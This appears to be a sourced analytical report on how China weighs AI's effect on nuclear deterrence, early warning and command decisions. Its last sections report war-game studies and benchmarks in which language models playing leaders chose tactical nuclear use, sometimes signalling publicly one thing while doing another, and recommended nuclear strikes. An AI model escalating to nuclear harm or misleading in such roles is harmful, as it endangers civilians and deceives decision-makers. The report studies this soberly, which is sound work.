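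A 2020 article in the *Journal of International Studies* had already made the opposite case. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, drones with conventional explosives are not effective against reinforced silos and have a much shorter range than ballistic missiles. They would also have to search for launchers in mountain caves and other remote places, or for submarines in a vast ocean.

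The article is almost certainly the one by Jia Zifang and Wang Dong in that journal's sixth issue of 2020, which Su and Yuan also translate. Jia and Wang accepted that AI could in theory improve a major power's surveillance of another's nuclear weapons, but wrote that "in reality it is not so simple". They thought that even with better surveillance, a major power's weapons would remain about as survivable as before, and that AI would have little effect on the weapons' ability to get past defences. They concluded that strategic stability among the major powers would not change in any essential way.

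Those who doubt that drone swarms could destroy China's missiles have the stronger argument on silos. A drone small enough to fly in a swarm cannot carry the explosives needed to break open a structure built to withstand a nuclear blast. The argument is less clear for mobile launchers. A small warhead could disable a lorry carrying a missile full of fuel, so the launcher's safety depends on distance and concealment. The *PLA Daily* article also listed command and warning systems among the targets. A radar cannot work from inside a cave, and a small explosion could disable its antenna. Such strikes could leave China with intact missiles but no warning of the next attack, and the objections about silos and terrain do not address that threat.

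In 2022, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting took a position close to Jia and Wang's, at least for the short term. They pointed out that efforts to locate nuclear weapons were still limited by a lack of data and difficulties in analysing it. They expected enough weapons to survive a nuclear or conventional first strike to cause unacceptable losses in return, and they saw no reason for a major power to attack first. But they also warned that in a crisis, AI-aided surveillance could shorten decision times and raise the risk of accidental escalation.

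### Can anyone find the launchers now?

The studies in the Times review do not settle this dispute. Noude replies that the review reports fears and forecasts, and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. The review also includes no official statement from Beijing.

Finding the missiles is probably still very hard. Software can examine only the pictures that a satellite or drone has taken, and those don't show the inside of a tunnel. Clouds block ordinary cameras. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but they pass overhead at intervals, and a missile launcher's driver who knows the timetable can stay under cover until they have gone.

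Missile launchers are also rare, so even an accurate program can produce far more false detections than real ones. Suppose a program examines a million pictures of heavy lorries, of which 100 show missile launchers. It correctly flags 99 of the launchers and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other lorries. It would produce about 1,000 false detections, or about ten for every real one. An attacker could check the detections with other sensors, but that takes time, and the lorries keep moving. The defender can make detection harder by using decoys or changing what the launchers look like.

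CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in an earlier study that Chinese experts tended to overestimate US military AI compared with what open sources reported, and sometimes cited outdated or inaccurate projections. The study likened this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Chinese fears about AI that can find missiles may be exaggerated too, but the study is limited evidence for this. AI has improved enormously since the study, and the US would keep a real breakthrough in finding mobile missiles highly secret, so open sources would probably miss it.

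Chinese opinion may have changed too. In 2023 Su and Yuan found that the Chinese writers they surveyed disagreed about AI's effect on deterrence but were confident overall that strategic stability would hold, partly because nuclear powers put so much effort into hardening, hiding and duplicating their forces. The Times review describes growing concern three years later. American progress may have worried people who used to be relaxed. But the two surveys covered different publications, and sceptics may have less reason to keep writing about the subject.

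### Dispersal, more warheads and less interest in limits

Beijing can act on this fear without first settling whether AI could find and destroy its missiles. Ding and Jiang cite the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin, who argues that a country's weapons decisions are more likely to follow from its sense of threat than from the threat itself. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing believes AI is making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

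China can respond by building more warheads, helping a larger share of them survive an attack, or getting more of the surviving warheads past American defences. Ding and Jiang say China is making its launch platforms more mobile and better at penetrating defences, citing the DF-41, an intercontinental missile that can carry several warheads. They say it is also improving concealment and developing electronic warfare, drones and directed-energy weapons, some of which could interfere with American surveillance and command. Ding and Jiang also want China to have better early warning, so that its leaders have more time to decide. Spreading the force among silos, road-mobile launchers and submarines means that an American success against one part would still leave the others.

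AI did not start the buildup, however. According to Zhang, China's leaders had settled its size by 2016, and Su and Yuan date the surge in Chinese writing on AI to 2017. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 description of the debate over China's motives gave missile defence and conventional precision weapons as examples of the new threats China might be responding to. AI seems to be a later argument for continuing the expansion, and it is hard to rebut because nobody can show Beijing that the Americans will not have a better program for finding missiles next year.

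The Times suggested, according to Noude, that fear of American AI could make China less willing to accept a cap on its arsenal, which is already much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Even if a treaty fixed the number of warheads, the share that would survive an attack could fall after a software update that no foreign inspector would see. Ding and Jiang write that inspectors can count missiles and visit test sites, but military AI consists largely of code that a government can run in ordinary data centres. Inspections could also show the United States where China keeps its missiles and how the units operate, which is the kind of data a program needs to search for them.

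Ding and Jiang's first recommendation is that China improve its own ability to fight with AI. They also want Beijing to promote international rules for military AI and to look for areas where it can cooperate with Washington.

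## How could AI combine sensor data and warn of a nuclear attack?

A country that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can try to detect the attack sooner. Over the past decade, China has launched satellites and built large radars that could give it early warning. Officers would have only minutes to interpret the sensor data, and some Chinese researchers think AI could do much of the sorting.

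### Satellites and radars

The most detailed official account of these sensors comes from the U.S. Department of Defense. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The department does not name a source for these times, which could be design targets rather than measurements.

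The satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where each can watch the same side of the Earth all day. China probably added two in 2024 and early 2025. Their Chinese name, Tongxin Jishu Shiyan, means "communications technology test", and Beijing says they are for telecommunications. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, counted three that outside analysts believe are warning satellites. She took the lack of public information about them as a sign that they are not purely civilian.

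China has large ground-based phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Cheng lists sites in Xinjiang, Gansu, Heilongjiang, Zhejiang and Shandong. The Strategic Support Force ran these radars until Xi dissolved it in 2024, and Cheng thinks the change has probably brought the warning system under closer CMC oversight. The radars can detect a missile thousands of kilometres away, and the US Defense Department expects China to use them to check alerts from the satellites.

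A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and its warhead travels roughly 400 kilometres a minute. A radar that detects the warhead 4,000 kilometres away therefore gives about ten minutes' warning, while a satellite alert four minutes after launch gives about 26. Satellites thus give China about 16 extra minutes, but its leaders can use all of that time only if they are willing to act before radar confirms the attack.

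### Is China moving to launch on warning?

The U.S. Department of Defense thinks China is building a capability for "early warning counterstrike", a term PLA authors also use. The department treats it as similar to launch on warning. Besides the sensors, its evidence includes a December 2024 exercise in which the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China. The department also thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with DF-31-class missiles, which use solid fuel and so don't need to be fuelled before launch.

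The combination of loaded silos, fast launches and infrared satellites makes most sense if China at least wants the option of firing early, because silos in known locations are vulnerable to attack. This evidence is not conclusive, since a country that planned to absorb an attack first would also want to fire its surviving missiles quickly, and warning satellites are useful for missile defence. The department says China "probably made progress" on this capability in 2024, and expects the PLA to keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade. Cheng also concludes that China is likely adopting the posture, though she is unsure how many silos it would cover and how certain leaders would have to be before firing.

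A test in September 2024 is weaker evidence. China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile from Hainan about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. Cheng cites Decker Eveleth of CNA, an American research organisation, who suggested that the PLA may have been simulating an early warning counterstrike. The Defense Department instead says the PLA was probably practising a wartime show of force and checking that the missile worked at full range.

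The American account is also getting old. War on the Rocks pointed out that much of the report's data stops in late 2024 or early 2025.

### The Chinese reply about no first use

When reporters asked about the American claims, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did not comment directly on the details. According to The Edge Singapore, Lin accused Washington of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces. Chinese military writers have argued that launch on warning is compatible with no first use, but the government has not officially said that it has adopted launch on warning.

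The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* states most clearly that a faster counterattack is consistent with China's no-first-use pledge. In the translation in Kulacki (2015), *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, the book says China must first have confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way, and that firing early would save the force from heavy losses. Kulacki noticed that the book does not specify how the PLA would confirm an attack. It also does not discuss the risk of launching by mistake because of a false or ambiguous warning, a damaged sensor or poor judgement.

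Researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering developed the idea in a series of papers between 2016 and 2020. They generally define early warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike, so Cheng infers that they consider it consistent with the pledge. They like it because China would no longer have to wait for a nuclear explosion before responding.

By contrast, Fu Cong, a former head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that launch on warning would violate no first use, and called on all nuclear states to give it up. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* calls for high alert but leaves out the 2013 edition's passage about firing before the enemy's warheads explode. Cheng reads the omission as a wish to keep the timing flexible. However, the 2020 book came from the National Defence University's press and the 2013 one from the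 Academy of Military Science, so the difference may only reflect a change of editors.

The military writers' argument holds only if the warning is correct, which depends on the sensors and how software combines their data.

### From a hot spot to a warning

Data fusion starts with detection. An infrared satellite measures brightness across a grid of pixels, and a simple program flags any pixel that gets brighter than a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter missiles but also causes more false alarms from reflected sunlight and fires. Machine learning can improve this trade-off by tracking how a bright spot changes over several seconds. A rocket's exhaust moves and then disappears when the engine stops, while a burning oil well stays in place.

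Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, a PLA school, have studied false alarms from infrared satellites. In 2019 they analysed the radiation from objects in space that can trigger these alarms, and a 2020 review covered ways to suppress them. Engineers would need this sort of catalogue before they could train a program to tell the sources apart. In 2021 three other Chinese researchers proposed combining several scans before declaring a detection. Their software predicts where a moving object should appear next and searches there, which helps rule out random noise because noise rarely moves along a believable path.

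Next, the software has to work out which reports belong to the same object. A single satellite gives a direction but no distance, a radar gives both, and each has small errors in timing and position. If the software matches reports incorrectly, officers will see one missile as two, or two as one. Simple programs pair the reports that lie closest together, which works for a lone missile but much less well for 50 flying close together. A machine-learning program can also compare brightness, speed and past movement, and learn from examples which reports tend to go together.

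The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), the missile maker that took up deep learning in 2015, works on this problem with sensors that combine data from several radars. Saalman adds that its programme included neural network compression, which shrinks a trained program so it can run on a small computer. Since a national warning centre has room for big computers, the compression work suggests that CASIC was thinking at least as much about missiles or mobile radars. Saalman's source is a 2018 *China Youth Daily* article, "When missiles meet artificial intelligence", and she reports no test results.

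The software then estimates the object's track. It predicts where the object should be, waits for the next measurement and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + weight × (measurement − prediction)

The weight is close to 1 when the sensor is accurate and close to 0 when it is noisy. For an ordinary ballistic warhead, machine learning adds little here. Once the engine has stopped, gravity determines most of the path, and a conventional program can calculate where the warhead will land.

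A hypersonic glide vehicle's path is harder to predict because the vehicle can turn. At five times the speed of sound it covers about 90 kilometres a minute, so a five-degree error in its estimated heading would put the predicted position nearly 80 kilometres off after ten minutes. A program trained on many example flights might learn which turns a glider can make at a given speed and height, and which it usually makes next.

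The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of such vehicles. Saalman mentions this in one sentence, citing a June 2022 story in the *South China Morning Post*, and does not describe the method, the test data or the accuracy. She lists it among improvements to China's own missiles, although an early warning academy would have more reason to track foreign ones. To judge any accuracy figure, a reader would need to know how many minutes ahead the program had to predict and whether it was tested on real flights. Chinese researchers are unlikely to have many recordings of American glider flights, so they probably used simulated flights.

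Accurately predicting a hypersonic glider's path would help a missile-defence crew more than a leader deciding on nuclear retaliation. Lora Saalman said in an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, that the United States presents its hypersonic gliders as conventional weapons. If they are conventional, a Chinese nuclear launch in response to one would break China's no-first-use pledge, even if an AI program had predicted the glider's path perfectly.

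After tracking an object, a warning system must classify it as a space rocket, a test missile, a warhead or a decoy. Chinese authors' use of machine learning is clearest at this step. In 2017 Li Changxi and colleagues published a method for recognising ballistic missiles with a neural network that combines measurements taken by several sensors at successive moments. Li and two colleagues followed it with another paper in 2018. Authors linked to the PLA's missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, have tried to make recognition faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors.

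No classifier can detect what is inside a warhead. In 2022, a Chinese expert said in the *Global Times* that it was virtually impossible to identify a Tomahawk cruise missile as nuclear or conventional after launch. Cruise missiles and bombers also give off much less heat than a large rocket, so they are hard to detect with infrared satellites. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* includes both in "strategic early warning", but the Jamestown Foundation found that PLA researchers usually discuss detecting them as part of air and missile defence, not as a trigger for nuclear retaliation.

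Finally, the software assigns a confidence score to its conclusion. A neural network can produce a score such as 97%, but it can't be treated as a probability until someone has checked it against real events. If the program is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 events that it scores at 97% will have been identified correctly. Engineers can check this for space launches, which are frequent, but not for nuclear attacks.

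### What an alarm is worth

Nuclear attacks, like missile launchers in satellite pictures, are rare, so most alarms from even an excellent sensor will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system assesses 1,000 launches or similar events a year, mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack, and detects 99% of real attacks. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year.

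The system then produces 0.1 false alarms a year, or one every ten years. It produces 0.00099 correct alarms a year, which is the one-in-1,000 chance of an attack multiplied by the 99% chance of detecting it. When the alarm sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

A warning system could add a second sensor with the same error rates and raise the alarm only if both agree. If the sensors' mistakes are completely independent, false alarms become 10,000 times rarer, and an alarm is about 99% likely to be real. But if the second sensor repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, there is a false alarm every 100 years, and an alarm is only about 9% likely to be real.

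| Rule for raising the alarm | One false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 years | about 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Both sensors agree, errors independent | 100,000 years | about 99% | 2 in 100 |
| Both agree, but the second repeats 10% of false alarms | 100 years | about 9% | 2 in 100 |
| Either sensor is enough | 5 years | about 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |

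If a better AI program made false alarms from a single sensor ten times rarer, an alarm would still be only about 9% likely to be real. To match two independent sensors, the program would have to make no more than one mistake in 100 million events, which nobody could test at 1,000 events a year.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. In a year of severe crisis, when that chance might be one in ten, leaders would be right to take an alarm from one sensor more seriously than in peacetime, but there would still be about a 50% chance that it was false. In practice that figure could be higher, because a crisis would probably bring more missile tests and conventional launches that the system could mistake for an attack.

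### Does fusion weaken the second check?

Before retaliating, the United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an incoming missile, a rule known as dual phenomenology. In practice these are mainly infrared satellites and radars. A glint of sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite will not cause one on a radar, so their errors should be close to independent. China now has both kinds of sensor and could adopt the same rule.

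Two analysts writing for the Jamestown Foundation think it probably has not. They argue that Chinese researchers are more interested in merging the data into a single assessment, which can make it hard to trace an alarm to a particular sensor. An officer with only minutes to decide might trust a confident assessment and never check whether the radar detected anything. If one program handles both sets of data, a flaw in it can also affect both, and the two sensors start to behave like those in the third row of the table.

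The Jamestown analysts acknowledge that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and can be faster. China could keep these advantages while running separate assessments for the satellites and the radars alongside the merged one. The analysts say that evidence of such an arrangement, which they call "dual algorithms", would change their minds.

The analysts' worry about sensor fusion is sound, but their conclusion about Chinese practice goes further than the evidence. They rely mostly on technical papers about recognising missiles more accurately, where launch procedures would be unlikely to come up. A rule about how many sensors must agree before China retaliates would be among its most closely guarded secrets. Its absence from engineering journals is therefore very weak evidence that the PLA lacks one, and the analysts admit that this is difficult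 to judge with high confidence.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The main Chinese argument for AI in early warning is that it would reduce mistakes and save time. Authors in the *Journal of Intelligence*, a Chinese publication, made this case in 2021. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, they worried that commanders would receive too much information about an enemy's actions to decide quickly or well. They thought AI could screen the data as it arrived, improve its quality and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time to respond. They also thought it could suggest responses. According to Saalman, Zhang Dongdong similarly argued in 2022 that more reliable detection would make a government less likely to misjudge what was happening.

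Faster software would probably save only a little time at the start of the process. If a satellite detects a launch after 90 seconds and the alert arrives after three or four minutes, the software can save two and a half minutes at most. It may save more later, when officers compare sensors and count warheads. The biggest saving would come from trusting the satellites' data enough not to wait for the radars, which on the rough figures above would give leaders about 16 more minutes. But they would lose the radars' independent check, which is worth more than the extra time.

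In her 2018 review of Chinese technical writings, Saalman argued that the Chinese worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, and Kania argued the same a year later. Saalman explained in the interview with Gady that the concern was that China might be too slow to anticipate and answer an attack, perhaps because an adversary had a new technology or precision weapon. The worry was reasonable, because for decades China had a small force and little means of seeing an attack coming.

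Requiring both sensors to detect an attack before raising the alarm is the better rule for a country that can still retaliate after being hit, even though the system would miss two attacks in 100. Letting either sensor raise the alarm, as in the last row of the table, would appeal to someone who mainly fears a missed attack, because the system then misses only one in 10,000, but it also produces a false alarm every five years. China would lose many of its missiles if its system missed an attack, but a launch on a false alarm could start the nuclear war it was trying to deter. The more warheads China can expect to survive an attack, the stronger the case for accepting some missed warnings.

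Some recent evidence suggests that speed still comes first. The Jamestown Foundation, citing a November 2025 publication from the US National Defense University, reports that a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. These may have been computer security measures unrelated to false alarms.

Chinese writers are concerned about false alarms, however. Saalman told Gady that military planners also recognised the danger, particularly if someone fed false information into their systems. The Air Force Early Warning Academy's studies are almost entirely about false alarms. In 2021 an author in the *PLA Daily* cited nuclear false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automating retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the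 major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces.

A person can catch a false warning, as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when warning systems reported an American attack. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, described his decision as "based on a guess and gut instinct", and thought that an officer who simply trusted the system might have set off a nuclear war. A program trained to recognise launches might have been less easily fooled than the Soviet system. It might also have given Petrov a 97% probability of attack, which would have been much harder to dismiss.

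### Learning from attacks that never happened

Chinese authors recognize that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a program on. One of them, cited in the Jamestown Foundation's survey, argued that scarce and poor-quality data would make AI especially unreliable in nuclear systems, where a wrong output could have very serious consequences. Kania also argued in 2019 that known weaknesses in AI could raise the risk of a false alarm, and that the shortage of data could make those weaknesses worse.

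The shortage affects some steps more than others. Countries launch space rockets and test missiles every year, so programs for detecting and tracking a single launch can learn from real examples. China's warning satellites are fairly new and have probably recorded fewer launches than American ones, which have operated since the early 1970s, but that gap will shrink.

The problem is much worse when software has to decide whether a group of launches is a nuclear attack. An attacker might fire dozens of missiles at once, release decoys, jam the radars and destroy some of the satellites beforehand. Chinese engineers would have to simulate all this, so the software could give a low score to a real attack that differed from their assumptions and a high score to an unusual exercise that resembled the simulation.

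More computing power or a larger model would not fix this, because the missing information is about what an adversary would do. Engineers can reduce the risk by having the program flag events unlike anything in its training data and pass them to a person without a score. But a real nuclear attack would be such an event, so the program would return the decision to the officers when they had the least time to make it.

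## What help would AI give commanders in deciding how to respond?

Once officers have accepted a warning as real, China's leaders have to choose a response. Software could summarise the situation, for example by turning satellite data and intelligence reports into a one-page briefing. It could also predict the opponent's next move, propose and rank several responses or, at the extreme, act without anyone's approval. Even a summary can influence the decision. If the program that screens warning data drops a doubtful radar reading, the leader who reads the briefing has one less reason to wait.

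Most Chinese proposals concern command in general, and in them AI would do no more than rank options. Yuan (2026) writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts expect an intelligent command system to assess the battlefield, predict how the fighting will develop and simulate the enemy's deployments. They also hope it will speed up the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of how a fighter makes decisions.

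### From simulated battles to a ranked list

A program can learn to rank options through reinforcement learning, by playing war games for a score. A simulator tracks the units on a map and calculates what happens when they move or fire. The score might be the territory held minus the units lost. After each game, the program becomes more likely to choose moves that led to high scores, and it may play millions of games. Some programs start by copying records of human games, which saves time but also passes on human habits.

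A commander's staff would enter the current situation and several possible plans into the program. It would simulate each plan many times, because luck and the enemy's choices differ from one run to the next. It would average each plan's scores and rank the plans from best to worst.

The ranking depends heavily on which situations the designers include and how they score the results. Suppose a program has to advise on a missile alarm, and its designers score the outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

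| Response | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on warning | −60 | −100 |
| Wait | −80 | 0 |

If every training game starts with a real attack, firing scores −60 and waiting scores −80, so the program puts firing at the top of the list. But suppose the alarm is only 9% likely to be real, as in the earlier example of two sensors that share some false alarms. The average scores are then:

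firing: 0.09 × (−60) + 0.91 × (−100) ≈ −96

waiting: 0.09 × (−80) + 0.91 × 0 ≈ −7

Waiting is now much better, and firing would be better only if the alarm were more than about 83% likely to be real. War games normally start with a war, so a designer could easily forget to include false alarms. The commander would see a neat ranked list whether or not the designer had included them.

### AlphaWar and the virtual commander

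In September 2017 Prophet 1.0, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams seven to one at a forum at the PLA's National Defence University. Nobody helped it during the games, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*.

The same institute also developed AlphaWar, which learns from military strategists and by playing against itself. Chen reported in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that the developers claimed AlphaWar had "passed the Turing test", by which they meant that experienced strategists who had played many rounds with or against it could not tell it was a machine.

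A program can play like a human without playing well, and AlphaWar still trailed the best human players at coordinating units and using weapons. Human-like play is useful in a sparring partner but matters much less in an adviser, where it could be a drawback if the program has copied the mistakes of the players it learned from.

Engineers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang built a "virtual commander". The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they had given it supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, though real headquarters stay under human command. The program imitates a human commander's experience, ways of thinking and personality, including the flaws. The team, led by Jia Chenxing, wanted a stand-in because the PLA has few senior commanders and they have little time for simulations.

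The virtual commander acts without approval, but only inside a simulation. It could still influence a real war if the PLA used it to test operational plans, because a leader in a crisis would then choose among plans that had done well against it.

### Language models, from Ernie to DeepSeek

In January 2024 the South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* described a paper that Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University had published the month before. According to the newspaper, a military AI turned sensor data and reports from front-line units into text or images and passed them to commercial language models. It then wrote its own follow-up prompts on tasks such as combat simulation, with no human involved. This would give commanders summaries and some predictions, and Sun's team wrote that the simulation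 results would "assist human decision-making".

The commercial models were reportedly Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. The company said it had no partnership with the university and that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the Chinese paper and rejected the claim of a link with the PLA. According to Verdict, Baidu also said the newspaper had later corrected its story to clarify that there was no direct connection.

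This dispute was mostly about Baidu's business ties. The episode suggests that PLA researchers were interested in using chatbots for command work by 2023, but it is poor evidence that front-line units were sending data to a chatbot.

A company's cooperation matters less now because the PLA can download capable Chinese models and run them on its own computers. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and was probably using them for intelligence work. Its evidence was a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool for open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. The contractor had an obvious reason to boast, but the claim is believable because language models are good at summarising public documents. Recorded Future also thinks the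 PLA fears that foreign agencies could mislead its analysts with AI-generated material. Yuan mentions another military use of DeepSeek, in robot dogs.

DataExa, a Chinese company, has developed a language model for military use. China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* lists the PLA Army and the Science and Technology Commission of the CMC among the company's customers. The paper also describes a procurement document for a training platform based on a large model, possibly for the National University of Defence Technology in Changsha. None of this shows that commanders use DataExa's model to make decisions.

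### Which projects concern nuclear forces?

The Chinese work looks quite different once the nuclear proposals are separated from the rest:

| Kind of help | Command in general | Nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | DeepSeek-based intelligence tool; Information Engineering University experiments | Zhang Dongdong on more reliable warning |
| Predicting | Simulating enemy deployments | Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng on using better reconnaissance to judge intentions |
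| Proposing and ranking | War-game programs such as AlphaWar, if engineers adapt them to give advice | Authors in the *Journal of Intelligence* (2021) on suggesting responses to an attack |
| Acting without approval | Virtual commander, in simulations only | A *PLA Daily* author warned against automating retaliation in 2021 |

The general column includes several programs that have been built, while the nuclear column contains only arguments from articles. According to Saalman's summary, Zhang also thought AI could improve autonomous nuclear delivery platforms, but those platforms carry weapons to their targets rather than help commanders decide whether to use them.

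The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study that found no mention of nuclear decision-making in more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI proposals. This is fairly good evidence against a large, openly tendered programme, but much weaker evidence against a secret one, since the PLA would be unlikely to advertise for help with launch decisions.

General command software could also affect nuclear decisions indirectly. Yuan points out that AI in non-nuclear systems can become entangled with nuclear forces where the two share command platforms. In 2019 Kania knew of no Chinese nuclear unit that used the PLA's shared command platform, but that information is seven years old.

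### Can software make up for commanders?

Writers in the *PLA Daily* consistently say that AI should not replace commanders in making the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. As a share of articles mentioning AI, those insisting on human authority rose from about 4.7% to 6.1%, so most of the increase in their number came from the newspaper publishing more about AI.

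The usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim found that these articles mention commanders and the battlefield well over 20 times as often as the Party. But the *PLA Daily* is the CMC's own newspaper, and Lim cautions that the counts show the institution's public position, not what officers privately believe. Officers may also defend the commander's role to protect their standing against both software and political interference.

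The PLA also wants to make decisions faster, and the claim that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making to 90 seconds adds to the pressure. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some PLA researchers propose mission command, which gives junior commanders more freedom to decide for themselves. It would be faster and would keep working if units lost contact with headquarters, but Party leaders strongly prefer central control. The RAND researchers expect the PLA to adopt it unevenly and incompletely.

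Party leaders may see AI as a way to avoid choosing between speed and central control. If software in Beijing could process all the incoming data, headquarters might respond quickly without trusting junior officers to act alone. The AI Frontiers commentary similarly describes steering operations from Beijing as a goal of China's military AI. The conflict between speed and control is smaller in nuclear command, because top leaders already hold authority and orders probably go directly to the launch units.

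Another RAND review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. It found that the PLA wants AI to strengthen its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, partly by combining information from land, sea, air and other domains. It also found that many PLA decision-makers were beginning to recognise major obstacles. Joining systems together could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

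Distrust of officers gives Xi another reason to want decision-support software. In a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Lim discusses, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul used thousands of Chinese procurement requests and suggested that China's leaders might look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The purges make this more plausible. The Jamestown Foundation thinks that the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli may have substantially reduced Xi's confidence in professional commanders. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

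Lim sees a contradiction between this turn to AI and the *PLA Daily*'s position, but the two could easily coexist in practice. An inexperienced commander can keep the final say and still approve whichever option is ranked first, especially under time pressure.

Lim's stronger objection is that a program relying on officers' reports will reproduce their exaggerations. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to overstate how ready their units are. In disciplinary rules from late 2025, the CMC warned units not to fake their combat readiness or training results. Programs that work mainly from sensor data are much less exposed to this problem. But a program that ranked nuclear responses would need an accurate count of the launchers able to fire, and some of that information would have to come from the units themselves. Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connected the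 purges with bad data for AI, which is not surprising because the newspaper answers to Xi's CMC.

### The King's College simulations

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the best-known experiment on AI and nuclear decisions, which had no connection with China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises between two invented nuclear powers. Three American language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the national leaders. Each model played six times against each of the others and once against a copy of itself.

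On every turn the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then chose both a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different measure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

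The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model picked any of the eight options to concede or surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one.

### Would a real command system behave like this?

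There are good reasons not to apply the 95% figure to a real command system. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Escalating was therefore often a good strategy. The models also had complete authority, with no advisers, launch crews or population to worry about. Payne writes that no one proposes giving language models this job. With only 21 games, the exact percentages are not very reliable, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

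The PLA would also be more likely to use Chinese models, whose results vary widely from test to test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on questions about nuclear policy. The escalation part had 76 scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's Ernie to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers.

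In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), the same DeepSeek model launched a nuclear attack in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did so in 87% to 100%. In Touchent's game, the opponent had no nuclear weapons, launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. The gap between 20% and at least 83% probably reflects differences in the questions more than any stable tendency in DeepSeek.

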